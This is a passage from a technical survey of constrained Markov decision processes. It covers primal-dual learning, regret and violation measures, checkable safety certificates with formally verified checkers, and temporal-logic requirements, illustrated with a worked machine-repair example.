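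An operator can also get the same occupancy measure by drawing one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies at the start and following it throughout. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show how to order these policies so that each differs from the next in a single state. When the policy randomises in only one state, the weight on each deterministic policy is the occupancy of the action it takes in that state, divided by the share of time it spends there. For the machine, this gives 0.5/0.847 = 0.59 for always fast and 0.41/1 = 0.41 for always careful.

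A policy can confine its randomness to a few early steps. Denardo and colleagues cite a theorem that some optimal policy becomes deterministic after finitely many steps. If the machine chooses careful five times and fast from then on, the cost is 0.9⁵ × 0.1525 = 0.09007, just over the limit of 0.09. Choosing careful a sixth time with probability 0.008 lowers the cost to 0.09, and the reward is again 1.41. This policy has to keep track of the step number, and after the sixth step the machine breaks down as often as it does under "always fast".

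Banning randomness makes the problem much harder. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, finding the best deterministic policy under a single limit is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. With two or more limits, even finding a deterministic policy that complies is NP-hard. Banning randomness also lowers the reward in the machine example, where the only compliant deterministic policy is "always careful", which earns 1 instead of 1.41.

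### Primal-dual learning

Rather than solve the linear program, most constrained reinforcement learning adjusts a policy and a multiplier in turn:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Improve the policy for the combined reward r − λc, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
3. Measure the new policy's cost.
4. Add η × (cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to 0.
5. Return to step 2.

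The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit d and falls while it is under. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) explains why this update makes sense. For a fixed λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of r·x − λ(c·x − d) that any policy achieves. D is a maximum of linear functions of λ, so it is convex, and its slope is d minus the cost of the maximising policy. The multiplier update in step 4 therefore moves λ downhill on D. The method is called dual descent if the policy update in step 2 finds the best policy every time, and primal-dual if it makes only a small improvement.

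Dual descent on the machine with η = 1 starts at λ = 0, where the always-fast policy is best. This policy exceeds the limit by 0.0625, so λ rises by that much each round. After 73 rounds, λ passes 41/9 and the always-careful policy becomes best. That policy is under the limit by 0.09, so λ falls by 0.09 and the always-fast policy is best again. The algorithm then switches between the two policies forever. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 41/9, but the policy still switches.

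Knowing the exact multiplier would not help find the policy, because all policies tie at λ = 41/9, as they did in Szepesvári's two-state example. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) note in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that recovering a policy from the optimal multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem.

In the long run, the policy is "always fast" in 59% of rounds, so the occupancy measure averaged over rounds converges to the optimal one. However, averaging the action probabilities with the same weights gives a policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.59 at every step, and its cost of 0.096 exceeds the limit.

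Another option is to store every policy from the run and draw one at random at deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and meets the limit only on average across draws. For the machine, 59% of draws would give a policy that exceeds the limit by 69%.

Even the average cost is over the limit for a while. Each update adds η times the excess to λ, so the total excess over T rounds is at most the final λ divided by η. For the machine this comes to about 4.5, so after 1,000 rounds the average cost is still about 0.0945. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by aiming for a slightly stricter limit. To come within ε of the best reward with no violation, the number of samples its method needs grows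 as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method. The method assumes a simulator that can start from any state-action pair.

### What a training run proves

Any λ from a primal-dual run can be used to certify an upper bound on the reward of compliant policies, given a V that satisfies the Bellman inequalities for r − λc. An operator may also want to certify that the resulting policy complies, but neither λ nor a convergence theorem proves this. A typical theorem shows that the average policy's cost approaches the limit at a certain rate, up to unspecified constants, while the operator needs to know whether one particular policy meets the limit.

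When the transition probabilities are known, the operator can check whether a policy meets the cost limit without considering how it was trained. The operator solves the flow constraints of the policy that will run for its occupancy measure x, then compares the expected cost c·x with the limit d. The next section shows how to turn this check into a certificate.

Verification becomes harder if the multiplier λ keeps changing after training. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train a policy that takes λ as an extra input, and λ continues to update while the system operates. The controller then switches behavior by design, and over time it samples its actions from the optimal policy. But λ gives the controller memory, so a certificate would have to cover every value λ might take as well as every state.

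### Violations that cancel

Learning takes many episodes, and the system may be running for real during all of them. Researchers score the whole process with two totals. Regret is the reward lost compared with always using the best compliant policy, and violation is the excess cost. The usual definition of violation over K episodes is

Σₖ (cost of πₖ − d),

in which an episode under the limit cancels one over it. The strong version replaces each negative term with zero. After 10,000 rounds of dual descent on the machine, the ordinary total is about 4.5 and the strong total about 370. The first stays bounded, while the second grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for past crashes by being extra careful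 later.

Efroni and colleagues compared both approaches for tabular problems, those with few enough states to list. Their methods based on linear programming keep strong regret and strong violation to about √K. Their dual and primal-dual methods achieve this rate only when errors can cancel, and Efroni and colleagues believed this weakness came from the methods rather than the proofs. The stronger guarantee takes a lot of computation because the methods that provide it solve a new linear program in every episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, one version of the program has on the order of a billion unknowns, and a smaller version has about a million.

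*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) reached √K regret with a dual method by adding a squared penalty on excess cost. Because the penalty is curved, a mixture of the machine's two actions now beats either one alone, so the policy need not switch between them. But the method must start with a policy known to be strictly under the limit, must know how far under it is, and must run that policy for a while before learning a better one.

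Stradi and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy, though their algorithm still takes the largest achievable slack as an input. In each episode, it sets the multiplier to a fixed large value if an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the limit, and to zero otherwise. Its strong regret and violation are about √K over K episodes, compared with K^0.93 for the previous method of this type. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 380,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

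A total violation of √K over K episodes still allows many episodes to exceed the limit. Müller and colleagues calculate that at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed it by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes, again ignoring constants.

Cancellation remains common in work on larger problems. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists it as a limitation of its result. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that total violation can be zero while strong violation grows linearly with the number of episodes. The meaning of "zero violation" therefore depends on which total it refers to.

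### Making the last policy converge

Operators usually deploy the final policy, so a growing number of papers try to make that policy converge, which is called last-iterate convergence. The main technique is to add a bonus equal to a small number τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The best policy for a given λ is then unique, and it changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. For the machine, some value of λ now makes 50/91 the single best probability of choosing fast.

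A smaller τ reduces how much the bonus distorts the problem, but makes the policy change more sharply with the multiplier λ. In the basic method of Lu and colleagues, the step size for λ is τ(1 − γ)³ divided by the number of limits, which is 0.00001 for τ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and one limit.

Their faster versions also add a small penalty on λ². How many policy updates it takes to get both the lost reward and the constraint violation down to the order of ε depends on how much the policy is optimized between changes to λ. The figures below omit constants and logarithms.

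| Policy updates per change in λ | Total updates | Total for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve for the best policy | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Two, from a good initial policy | 1/ε^2.75 | about 300,000 |
| One, from a good initial policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 10 million |
| One, from any initial policy | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |

These results assume the Slater condition and, in their basic form, exact evaluation of each policy. Unlike most earlier work, they do not need to assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The machine would violate that assumption because it always starts out working. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, by Ding, Wei and colleagues, needed the assumption for a rate of 1/ε⁶ with a single limit. It also presents a much faster method, but Lu and colleagues note that this method's rate depends on constants that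 may be unbounded.

If the transition probabilities are known, a method by Grontas and colleagues achieves last-iterate convergence without changing the problem. It alternates between solving the MDP with a penalty for moving away from the current occupancy measure and moving to the nearest point that satisfies the limits. If no policy can meet the limits, the method detects this and finds a policy that violates them as little as possible.

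All of these guarantees are approximate, so the final policy may still be slightly over the limit. Training against a stricter limit leaves room for this error, and evaluating the final policy shows whether it meets the original limit.

### Limits on long-run averages

Some limits concern the long-run average cost per step, with no discounting. The occupancy measure is then the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. Setting γ = 1 in the flow constraints gives

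Σₐ x(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

together with a separate requirement that the entries sum to 1. The starting distribution has dropped out, and this causes trouble. The earlier proof that every feasible x belongs to a policy ended with Σ|D| ≤ γ Σ|D|, which forces D to be zero only if γ is below 1.

The linear program is still exact for unichain MDPs, in which every deterministic policy eventually settles into the same group of states from any starting state. The machine is unichain. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives an example that isn't. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the right room, and it must spend at least half of all steps staying in the left room.

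The linear program's best x puts ½ on staying left and ½ on staying right, for a reward of ½. The policy read from this x always stays, so the robot, which starts on the left, never leaves and earns nothing. To earn anything, a memoryless policy has to keep moving between the rooms, and the moves use up steps. If it leaves the left room with probability 0.01 and the right room with probability 0.0102, it meets the limit and earns 0.490. Smaller probabilities bring the reward closer to ½, but no memoryless policy reaches it, so none is optimal. A policy with memory can reach ½ by staying in each room for slowly lengthening stretches.

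The robot's MDP is weakly communicating, which means that some policy can keep moving among all the states except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. In such problems, the occupancy measures of memoryless policies can form a non-convex set, so the usual argument for strong duality fails. Yu and colleagues proved, without needing the Slater condition, that strong duality still holds if the states and actions are finite and some policy meets the limit.

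The proof shows that this set is missing only some boundary points of the linear program's feasible region. The set contains the whole interior, so memoryless policies can come arbitrarily close to the linear program's best value. It also contains every corner, so for any fixed λ the best combined reward is the same in both problems. Duality for the linear program therefore carries over, and a multiplier can still be used to prove a tight bound on what compliant policies can earn. However, the optimal x may not correspond to any memoryless policy, so compliance has to be checked on the policy itself.

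Yu and colleagues use the theorem to analyse a primal-dual learner whose states are described by features. Over T steps, its regret and violation grow as T^(2/3), down from T^(3/4), with cancellation allowed. The learner must be given the slack, and the analysis assumes that an optimal memoryless policy exists, so it does not apply to the robot. They leave open whether strong duality over memoryless policies extends to multichain MDPs, such as one where the robot must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters.

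## What is a checkable certificate, and how well do existing checkers work?

Even if a trained policy looks compliant, someone still has to prove that it is. When the transition probabilities are known, the proof can be a cost bound function W that assigns a number to each state. In every state, W must be at least the immediate cost plus γ times the expected next W. Applying this inequality repeatedly, as with the Bellman inequality, shows that W at the starting state is at least the expected discounted cost. The actions that the inequality must cover depend on the claim being proved.

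### Three claims about the machine

Consider the policy that chooses fast with probability 50/91 whenever the machine is working. To prove that it meets the limit of 0.09, take W(working) = 0.9 and W(broken) = 1.81. The claim is about one policy, so the checker averages over that policy's actions and tests one inequality per state. A working machine breaks with probability 0.2 × 50/91 = 10/91, which gives

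- working: 0.9 ≥ 0.9 × (81/91 × 0.9 + 10/91 × 1.81) = 0.9
- broken: 1.81 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81.

Both hold. The machine starts out working, so its discounted cost is at most 0.9 and its normalised cost is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

An operator who expects the policy to keep changing may want a bound that covers every policy. The inequality must then hold for each action separately. With W(working) = 1.6 and W(broken) = 2.44, the checker tests

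- careful: 1.6 ≥ 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44
- fast: 1.6 ≥ 0.72 × 1.6 + 0.18 × 2.44 = 1.5912
- repair: 2.44 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.44.

Therefore, no policy can have a normalised cost above 0.16. The true maximum is 0.153, reached by always choosing fast, so the bound is slightly loose but uses round numbers.

The third claim is that no policy earns 1.5 with a cost of at most 0.09. The evidence is the multiplier λ = 41/9 with V(working) = 10 and V(broken) = 40/9. As shown earlier, these values prove that compliant policies earn at most 1.41. An operator who sees this proof knows that more training will not help and that either the target or the limit has to change.

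If the machine starts out broken, no policy can meet the limit. To prove this, take L(working) = 0 and L(broken) = 1. For every action, the current state's L is at most the immediate cost plus γ times the expected next L. The inequalities are 0 ≤ 0 for careful, 0 ≤ 0.18 for fast and 1 ≤ 1 for repair. Every policy therefore has a normalised cost of at least 0.1 when the machine starts out broken.

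### Why checking is cheap

Each inequality involves one cost, one list of transition probabilities and the values of W at the states on that list. The checker reads each transition once, multiplies, adds and compares. With a million states, ten actions in each and five possible next states per action, it does 50 million multiplications, which take a twentieth of a second at a billion per second. Exact fractions would take longer. Value iteration makes a similar pass over all the transitions thousands of times when γ is close to 1.

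The inequalities are also independent, so several computers can share the work, and a failed test identifies the state and action where the proof fails. A policy is less convenient as evidence because, as Baier and colleagues point out, a user who receives only a policy has to compute its probabilities in the resulting process before knowing whether it meets the requirement.

### Farkas' lemma

All of these proofs are instances of a result about linear inequalities known as Farkas' lemma. For any matrix A and vector b, exactly one of the following is true:

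- some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b
- some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and b·y < 0.

The two cannot both be true, because then 0 ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b < 0. A checker relies only on this chain of inequalities. The harder half of the lemma is that one of the two is always true, which guarantees that every impossible demand has a certificate.

For the machine, the unknown x is the occupancy measure, and the demands are the flow constraints, a reward of at least 1.5 and a cost of at most 0.09. The entries of y are the weights V on the flow constraints, 1 on the reward demand and 41/9 on the cost demand. The flow constraints imply that r·x − (41/9) c·x is at most 1, but the reward and cost demands imply that it is at least 1.5 − 0.41 = 1.09.

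*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) applies Farkas' lemma to the probability of ever reaching a goal state, without discounting. It assumes that every policy eventually reaches either the goal or a failure state. One kind of certificate is a list z, with one number per state, which shows that a constraint holds for every policy. The other is a list y, with one non-negative number per state-action pair, which shows that some policy satisfies the constraint. Each number in y acts as an expected number of visits.

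| Claim | Evidence | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy reaches the goal with probability at most q | z | For each action, z is at least the expected next z; z at the start is at most q |
| Every policy reaches it with probability at least q | z | For each action, z is at most the expected next z; z at the start is at least q |
| Some policy reaches it with probability at least q | y | Visits to each state are at most the arrivals there; arrivals at the goal are at least q |
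| Some policy reaches it with probability at most q | y | Visits to each state are at least the arrivals there; arrivals at the goal are at most q |

In the table, z is 1 at the goal and 0 in the failure state, and arrivals at the starting state include the start itself. The tests on y resemble the flow constraints, but use inequalities instead of equations. For a claim of "at least q", undercounting visits is harmless because it can only make the stated probability too low. The direction of the inequalities matters just as much for costs, because the total cost leaves out the cost of any visits missing from the flow.

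The machine's optimal occupancy measure under the limit is evidence of this kind. It satisfies the flow constraints exactly and has a cost of 0.09, so some policy meets the limit.

Earlier work often offered a "witnessing subsystem" instead, a part of the model that reaches the goal with enough probability by itself. Funke and colleagues argue that this is a poor certificate, because verifying the subsystem is as hard as the original problem. It is more useful for debugging, since it shows which states are responsible for the result. When the claim is that the probability of reaching the goal is at least q, the states with non-zero entries in a certificate form a witnessing subsystem. Finding the smallest such subsystem is NP-complete even when the model has no actions to choose from and no loops.

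### Several requirements at once

An operator might ask for a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 and hits an error with probability at most 0.2. Baier and colleagues (2024) handle such combinations by adding one inequality on y for each requirement. A certificate that no policy meets all the requirements contains a weight for each requirement and a number for each state, like λ and V in the machine example.

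This leads to a simple algorithm that looks for a certificate that a suitable policy exists and, if there isn't one, for a certificate that no such policy exists. In the worst case this means solving two linear programs instead of one. A Python prototype did this for models with 184 to about 14,700 states. The linear programs took less than two seconds on average for every model, but building the largest network model took 72 seconds. The model checker Storm answered most of the same questions in under 0.1 seconds without producing certificates, so at this size most of the extra time came from the prototype itself.

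### What goes wrong without discounting

Unrolling the inequality for W over T steps leaves a final term, γᵀ E[W(s_T)], which shrinks to zero as T grows. Without discounting, this term may never shrink, and false claims can then pass the test.

Suppose a robot can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which takes it to the goal or to a dead end with probability ½ each. Someone claims that every policy reaches the goal with probability at least ½, and offers z = ½ for the starting state. The expected next z is ½ under either action, so both inequalities hold. But the claim is false, because a robot that always waits never reaches the goal.

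The starting state and its "wait" action form an end component, a set of states and actions in which a policy can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Funke and colleagues assume that a model has no end components. If it does, a standard preprocessing step merges each one into a single state, but the user then has to trust that step or check it separately.

Chatterjee and colleagues handle end components with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The rank is 0 at the goal. Elsewhere, for a claim about every policy, the rank must be at least 1 plus the smallest rank among the possible next states, whichever action the policy takes. A finite rank proves that every policy has some chance of reaching the goal from that state. The checker also requires a finite rank wherever the claimed probability is positive. For the robot, "wait" leads only back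 to the same state, so that state's rank must be at least 1 more than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the checker rejects the claim.

If the claim is that some policy does well, the ranking only needs to follow actions whose expected next value is at least the current value. Upper bounds on the probability of reaching a state need no ranking. This helps with safety, where the usual claim is that no policy reaches a dangerous state with probability above q.

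These are known as fixed-point certificates. A fixed point of the Bellman equation is a list of values, one per state, that an update leaves unchanged. Without discounting there may be several, and the smallest is the list of true probabilities. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, if an update does not increase any value in a list, then each value is an upper bound on the true probability for its state.

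Discounted costs fit into this scheme too. If we add a "stopped" state that the process moves to with probability 1 − γ after each step, the expected total cost before stopping equals the discounted cost. Every other state can have rank 1, because it can reach the stopped state in one step. W(working) = 1.6 with W(broken) = 2.44 is then a valid fixed-point certificate. The claim about earning 1.5 would need some rewriting first, because these certificates assume non-negative rewards attached to states, while r − λc is negative for repairs.

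### Requirements on endless behaviour

Some requirements concern an endless run, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" or "the robot returns to its charger again and again". These are called ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton that reads the run can determine whether it satisfies the requirement. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for combinations of these requirements.

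The method combines the model with the automata, so that each state also records the progress of each requirement. Every policy eventually stays in some end component, and the states it keeps visiting there determine which requirements it satisfies. The problem then reduces to the probability of reaching suitable end components, for which the earlier certificates work.

The end components need separate certificates. To prove that a set of states is connected, the method picks one reference state and gives every other state two numbers, one to show that the state can reach the reference state and one to show that the reference state can reach it. A ranking function of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues use then shows that no end component extends beyond the listed sets.

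Proving that no end component satisfies several requirements together is harder, because the certificate must rule out every combination of ways to satisfy them. Ten requirements with two ways to satisfy each give 1,024 combinations. Deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely to be possible in general.

Certifying the list of end components added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of 167 benchmark models. The few models that took nearly twice as long or timed out had more than 15 million states or a great many end components. On 165 instances, certifying full queries often took no more than twice as long as answering them, though some cases were much slower. The fixed-point certificates were faster to compute for a single reachability question, but they do not cover several requirements at once.

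### Rounding

A correct algorithm can produce an invalid certificate because of rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with about 16 significant digits, and round each result to the nearest number they can represent. If the two sides of an inequality are exactly equal, rounding one in the wrong direction breaks the inequality, as happened with the machine's value of 15.254.

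The simplest remedy is to compute with exact fractions throughout. Chatterjee and colleagues use an exact version of policy iteration, and every certificate it finishes computing is valid, but the numerators and denominators can become very long.

They also adapted interval iteration, which runs in floating point. For probabilities, it starts one list of values at 0 and another at 1, then updates both until they nearly meet. In exact arithmetic, each list would be a valid certificate at every step. To make this work with rounding, they tried two changes. Safe rounding always rounds the lower list down and the upper list up. Smoothing replaces the updated list B(x) with the mixture

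θx + (1 − θ)B(x),

where θ is between 0 and 1. If x is at most this mixture, subtracting θx and dividing by 1 − θ shows that x is at most B(x), so the certificate is also valid for the original problem. Smoothing makes the lists keep moving strictly towards each other, which leaves some slack to absorb rounding errors, but they converge more slowly.

In tests, standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Safe rounding and smoothing both reduced the number, and the best variant combined safe rounding with light smoothing (θ = 0.05). Without safe rounding, smoothing worked well only when θ was close to 1.

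### How well does the verified checker scale?

Chatterjee and colleagues built both methods into Storm. Storm takes a short description of a model, lists all its states and transitions, and computes a lower and an upper bound for every state, whose relative difference is at most one millionth. It then tests both certificates in exact arithmetic. A separate checker can test them again.

This separate checker is formally verified. The team used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that any claim with a valid certificate is true and that the checking algorithm is correct. Isabelle then generated the executable checker from the verified definitions.

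The benchmarks were 366 instances from the standard Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set and 71 models with more varied structure, added because the standard set has no non-trivial end components. These add up to 437, but the reported total is 447. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit.

Exact policy iteration or the best variant of interval iteration produced a valid certificate for 396 of the 447 instances, or 89%. Neither method was better overall, and each solved many instances that the other could not. On the remaining 51, exact policy iteration ran out of time or memory, and interval iteration either did the same or gave an invalid certificate.

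Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Adding the verified checker roughly doubled the running time again and caused some further runs to exceed the time or memory limit. Size mattered more than method:

| States in the model | Producing a certificate | Verified checking |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100,000 | Usually under a minute | A few seconds |
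| Up to about 1 million | Varies | Usually within 30 seconds |
| More than 10 million | Usually times out | Rarely gets that far |

These sizes are useful for a communication protocol or a small controller. The model of fifty machines with one repair crew has about 10¹⁵ states, a hundred million times as many as the models at which certificate generation usually fails.

The checks also helped during development, when they exposed bugs in the team's own code for computing certificates.

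### The parts that remain unverified

The Isabelle/HOL proof covers the certificate check but not the steps that prepare its input. Storm's translation of the short description into the full list of transitions is unverified, as is the code that writes the model and certificate to files and reads them back. If the translation swapped two probabilities, the checker could accept a valid certificate for the wrong model. Separately, the probabilities in the description may themselves be wrong whenever they come from data.

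Reading the files is also the main bottleneck in the verified checker. Model checkers have mostly exchanged full models as text, in formats specific to each tool. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared binary format that can store probabilities as exact fractions. The leading model checkers Storm, PRISM and mcsta now support it. The format should make loading faster, and it lets different tools work on the same model file. A verified checker would still need verified code to read the format, because malformed files can cause errors. The developers of mcsta added a strict validator to catch such files.

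Another approach is to verify the solver instead of its answers. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of interval iteration correct, from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code with safe rounding. In the paper's tests, the verified code's speed was competitive with that of unverified tools.

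Existing solvers can return wrong answers. The usual version of value iteration, for example, stops when two successive answers are close together, even though both may be far from the true value. Suppose a part fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, and we want the probability that it ever fails. The true answer is 1. Starting from 0, the first update gives 10⁻⁷. If the stopping threshold is 10⁻⁶, the algorithm stops there and returns a failure probability of almost zero. A checker would reject this value as an upper bound, because another update increases it to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

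Sound replacements for value iteration exist, but people have made mistakes when describing and implementing them. Kohlen and colleagues mention published pseudocode with an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and an implementation of interval iteration in mcsta that failed to converge on some inputs.

A verified solver needs no certificates, but its proof covers only one algorithm, and any new optimisation needs a new proof. A verified checker works with any solver, including a commercial one or a neural network that outputs a candidate W. The checker seems the better choice for reinforcement learning because methods there change quickly.

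### One certificate for many policies

A certificate can also guide a controller while it runs. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) uses certificates to describe a large set of acceptable policies instead of one. The setting is a stochastic game, an MDP with an opponent who controls some of the choices. The certificate proves that the system stays in a safe region with at least a given probability, whatever the opponent does. The controller can then choose among the permitted actions at each step, for example in response to new information about its surroundings.

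The same idea works for the machine's cost limit. Take W(working) = 0.9 and W(broken) = 1.81 again, and let p be the probability of choosing fast. The expected next W, multiplied by γ, is 0.81 for careful and 0.9738 for fast, so the inequality in the working state is

0.9 ≥ 0.81 + 0.1638p.

The inequality holds for every p up to 50/91. The two numbers therefore certify every policy that keeps p at or below 50/91, even if p changes from step to step or depends on the past. A learning algorithm could keep adjusting p within this range without a new certificate. Rounding 50/91 up to 0.5495 would break the inequality and put the policy's true cost slightly over the limit.

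The range excludes some compliant policies. For example, a policy could start with p = 1 and switch to p = 0 early enough to stay within the limit, but the certificate would reject its first step. Baier and colleagues' method can also miss policies that would meet the requirement, a loss they accept in exchange for rules that the controller can apply one state at a time. They prove that when the goal is to do as well as possible from every state, the certificate permits at least one policy and every policy it permits is optimal. So far they have a proof-of-concept tool and a case study in which a controller adapts its behaviour as it runs.

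## What does a limit on expected cost leave out?

Most of the certificates so far bound an expected total, which is an average over all the runs a policy might produce. Operators also ask questions about single runs, and these often can't be answered from the occupancy measure x. Each run has its own occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) point out in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that x is the mean of these occupancies, and that very different collections of runs can have the same mean.

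### Same averages, different runs

Under the machine's limit of 0.09, choosing fast with probability 50/91 at every working step has the same occupancy measure as tossing a weighted coin once, then always choosing fast (59% of runs) or always choosing careful (41%). The two methods therefore have the same expected discounted total for every reward and cost that anyone could define on these states and actions. Their runs look quite different:

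| | New random choice at every step | One coin toss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Normalised repair cost | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Runs that break down within 20 steps | 90% | 58% |
| Runs that ever break down | 100% | 59% |
| Long-run share of steps spent broken | 9.9% in every run | 16.7% in 59% of runs, none in the rest |

Which is better depends on the operator. With a hundred machines, the coin toss would concentrate all the repairs on about 59 of them. The earlier result that policies don't need memory applies only to requirements on averages. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) point out in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that memoryless policies cannot always match another policy's distribution over runs.

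### The probability of ever failing

A probability is also an expectation, so some requirements on runs can still be written as expected costs. To limit the chance that the machine ever breaks down, we can assign a cost of 1 to the first breakdown and 0 to later ones. If a failure ends the run, as a crash might, we make the failed state absorbing (no action leaves it) and count the cost once, on entry. If the system carries on, as the machine does, the state needs an extra flag that records whether a breakdown has already happened. Without discounting, a run's total cost is 1 if it contains a breakdown and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the probability of ever breaking down. This is linear in the expected number of visits, and the reachability certificates from the previous section apply.

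Discounting gives little weight to late failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a system that is certain to fail at that step would pass a limit of 0.01. The expected discounted cost of a failure is the probability that it happens before the run ends, if the run stops with probability 0.01 after each step. That may suit a mission of uncertain length that lasts about 100 steps on average, but it does not suit a plant that should run for years.

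A limit on expected discounted cost also bounds the probability of failure within a fixed period. If a failure has a cost of 1, a failure within the first T steps adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so its probability is at most the expected discounted cost divided by γᵀ. For 500 steps at γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. At γ = 0.9999, the same limit gives a bound of 0.0105.

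A single discounted occupancy measure can't express a problem that discounts the reward but not the failures. Suppose the probability that the machine ever breaks down must be at most 0.3. The best policy chooses fast on the first step and, if the machine is still working, chooses fast again on the second step with probability 0.625. If the machine is still working after that, the policy always chooses careful. Once the machine has broken down, the limit no longer matters and the policy always chooses fast. The probability of a breakdown is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the discounted reward is 12.82, compared with 10 for always choosing careful.

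Some memoryless policy has the same discounted occupancy measure, even when the state includes the flag. But that policy chooses fast with a fixed probability until the machine first breaks, so the machine eventually breaks with probability 1.

### Rules about the order of events

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements such as "avoid A until you have visited B". Software can translate a formula into a finite automaton, like those in the previous section. For "no second breakdown", the automaton needs three states: no breakdowns so far, one, and more than one. In the combined model, called the product, satisfying the formula means ending in an accepting state.

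If the run has a fixed length, the problem is still a linear program. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) gives a value of 1 to runs that end in an accepting state and requires the expected value to be at least 1 − δ, which adds one constraint. There is no discounting, so late failures count in full. But the program can be large. With 1,000 states, ten actions, five automaton states and 100 steps, it has about five million unknowns.

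With two agents, the numbers of states and actions multiply. To avoid this, Kalagarla and colleagues solve a smaller problem for each agent, assuming the other obeys its own rules with high probability but otherwise does whatever most reduces the shared reward. In their tests, this cut problem size and running time by about a factor of ten, with rewards close to the best possible.

Requirements with deadlines need counters in the state. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) handles requirements such as reaching a place by a deadline and then staying there for a set time. To track the stay, the state includes a counter that goes up by one each step the robot stays and returns to zero when it leaves. Requiring a 60-step stay therefore multiplies the number of states by about 60.

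Discounted rewards and undiscounted requirements conflict again when runs never end. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) maximises a discounted reward while satisfying a temporal-logic formula with probability 1. A run satisfies the formula if it makes certain "accepting" transitions infinitely often. The method turns this into a reachability problem by giving each accepting transition some chance of leading to a new absorbing state. A policy then satisfies the formula with probability 1 exactly when it reaches that state with probability 1.

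The method uses two occupancy measures, a discounted one (y) for the reward and an undiscounted one (x) for visits before absorption. Both must come from the same policy, so in every state that the policy visits,

x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′) = y(s, a) / Σₐ′ y(s, a′).

Because this equation isn't linear, the method considers only deterministic policies on the product. It gives each action a yes-or-no variable that forces both x and y to zero if the policy doesn't use that action. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is generally much harder to solve than a linear program. A checker can still confirm that the policy satisfies the formula, but linear-programming duality no longer provides a short proof that no other policy earns more.

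### Limits that hold in every run

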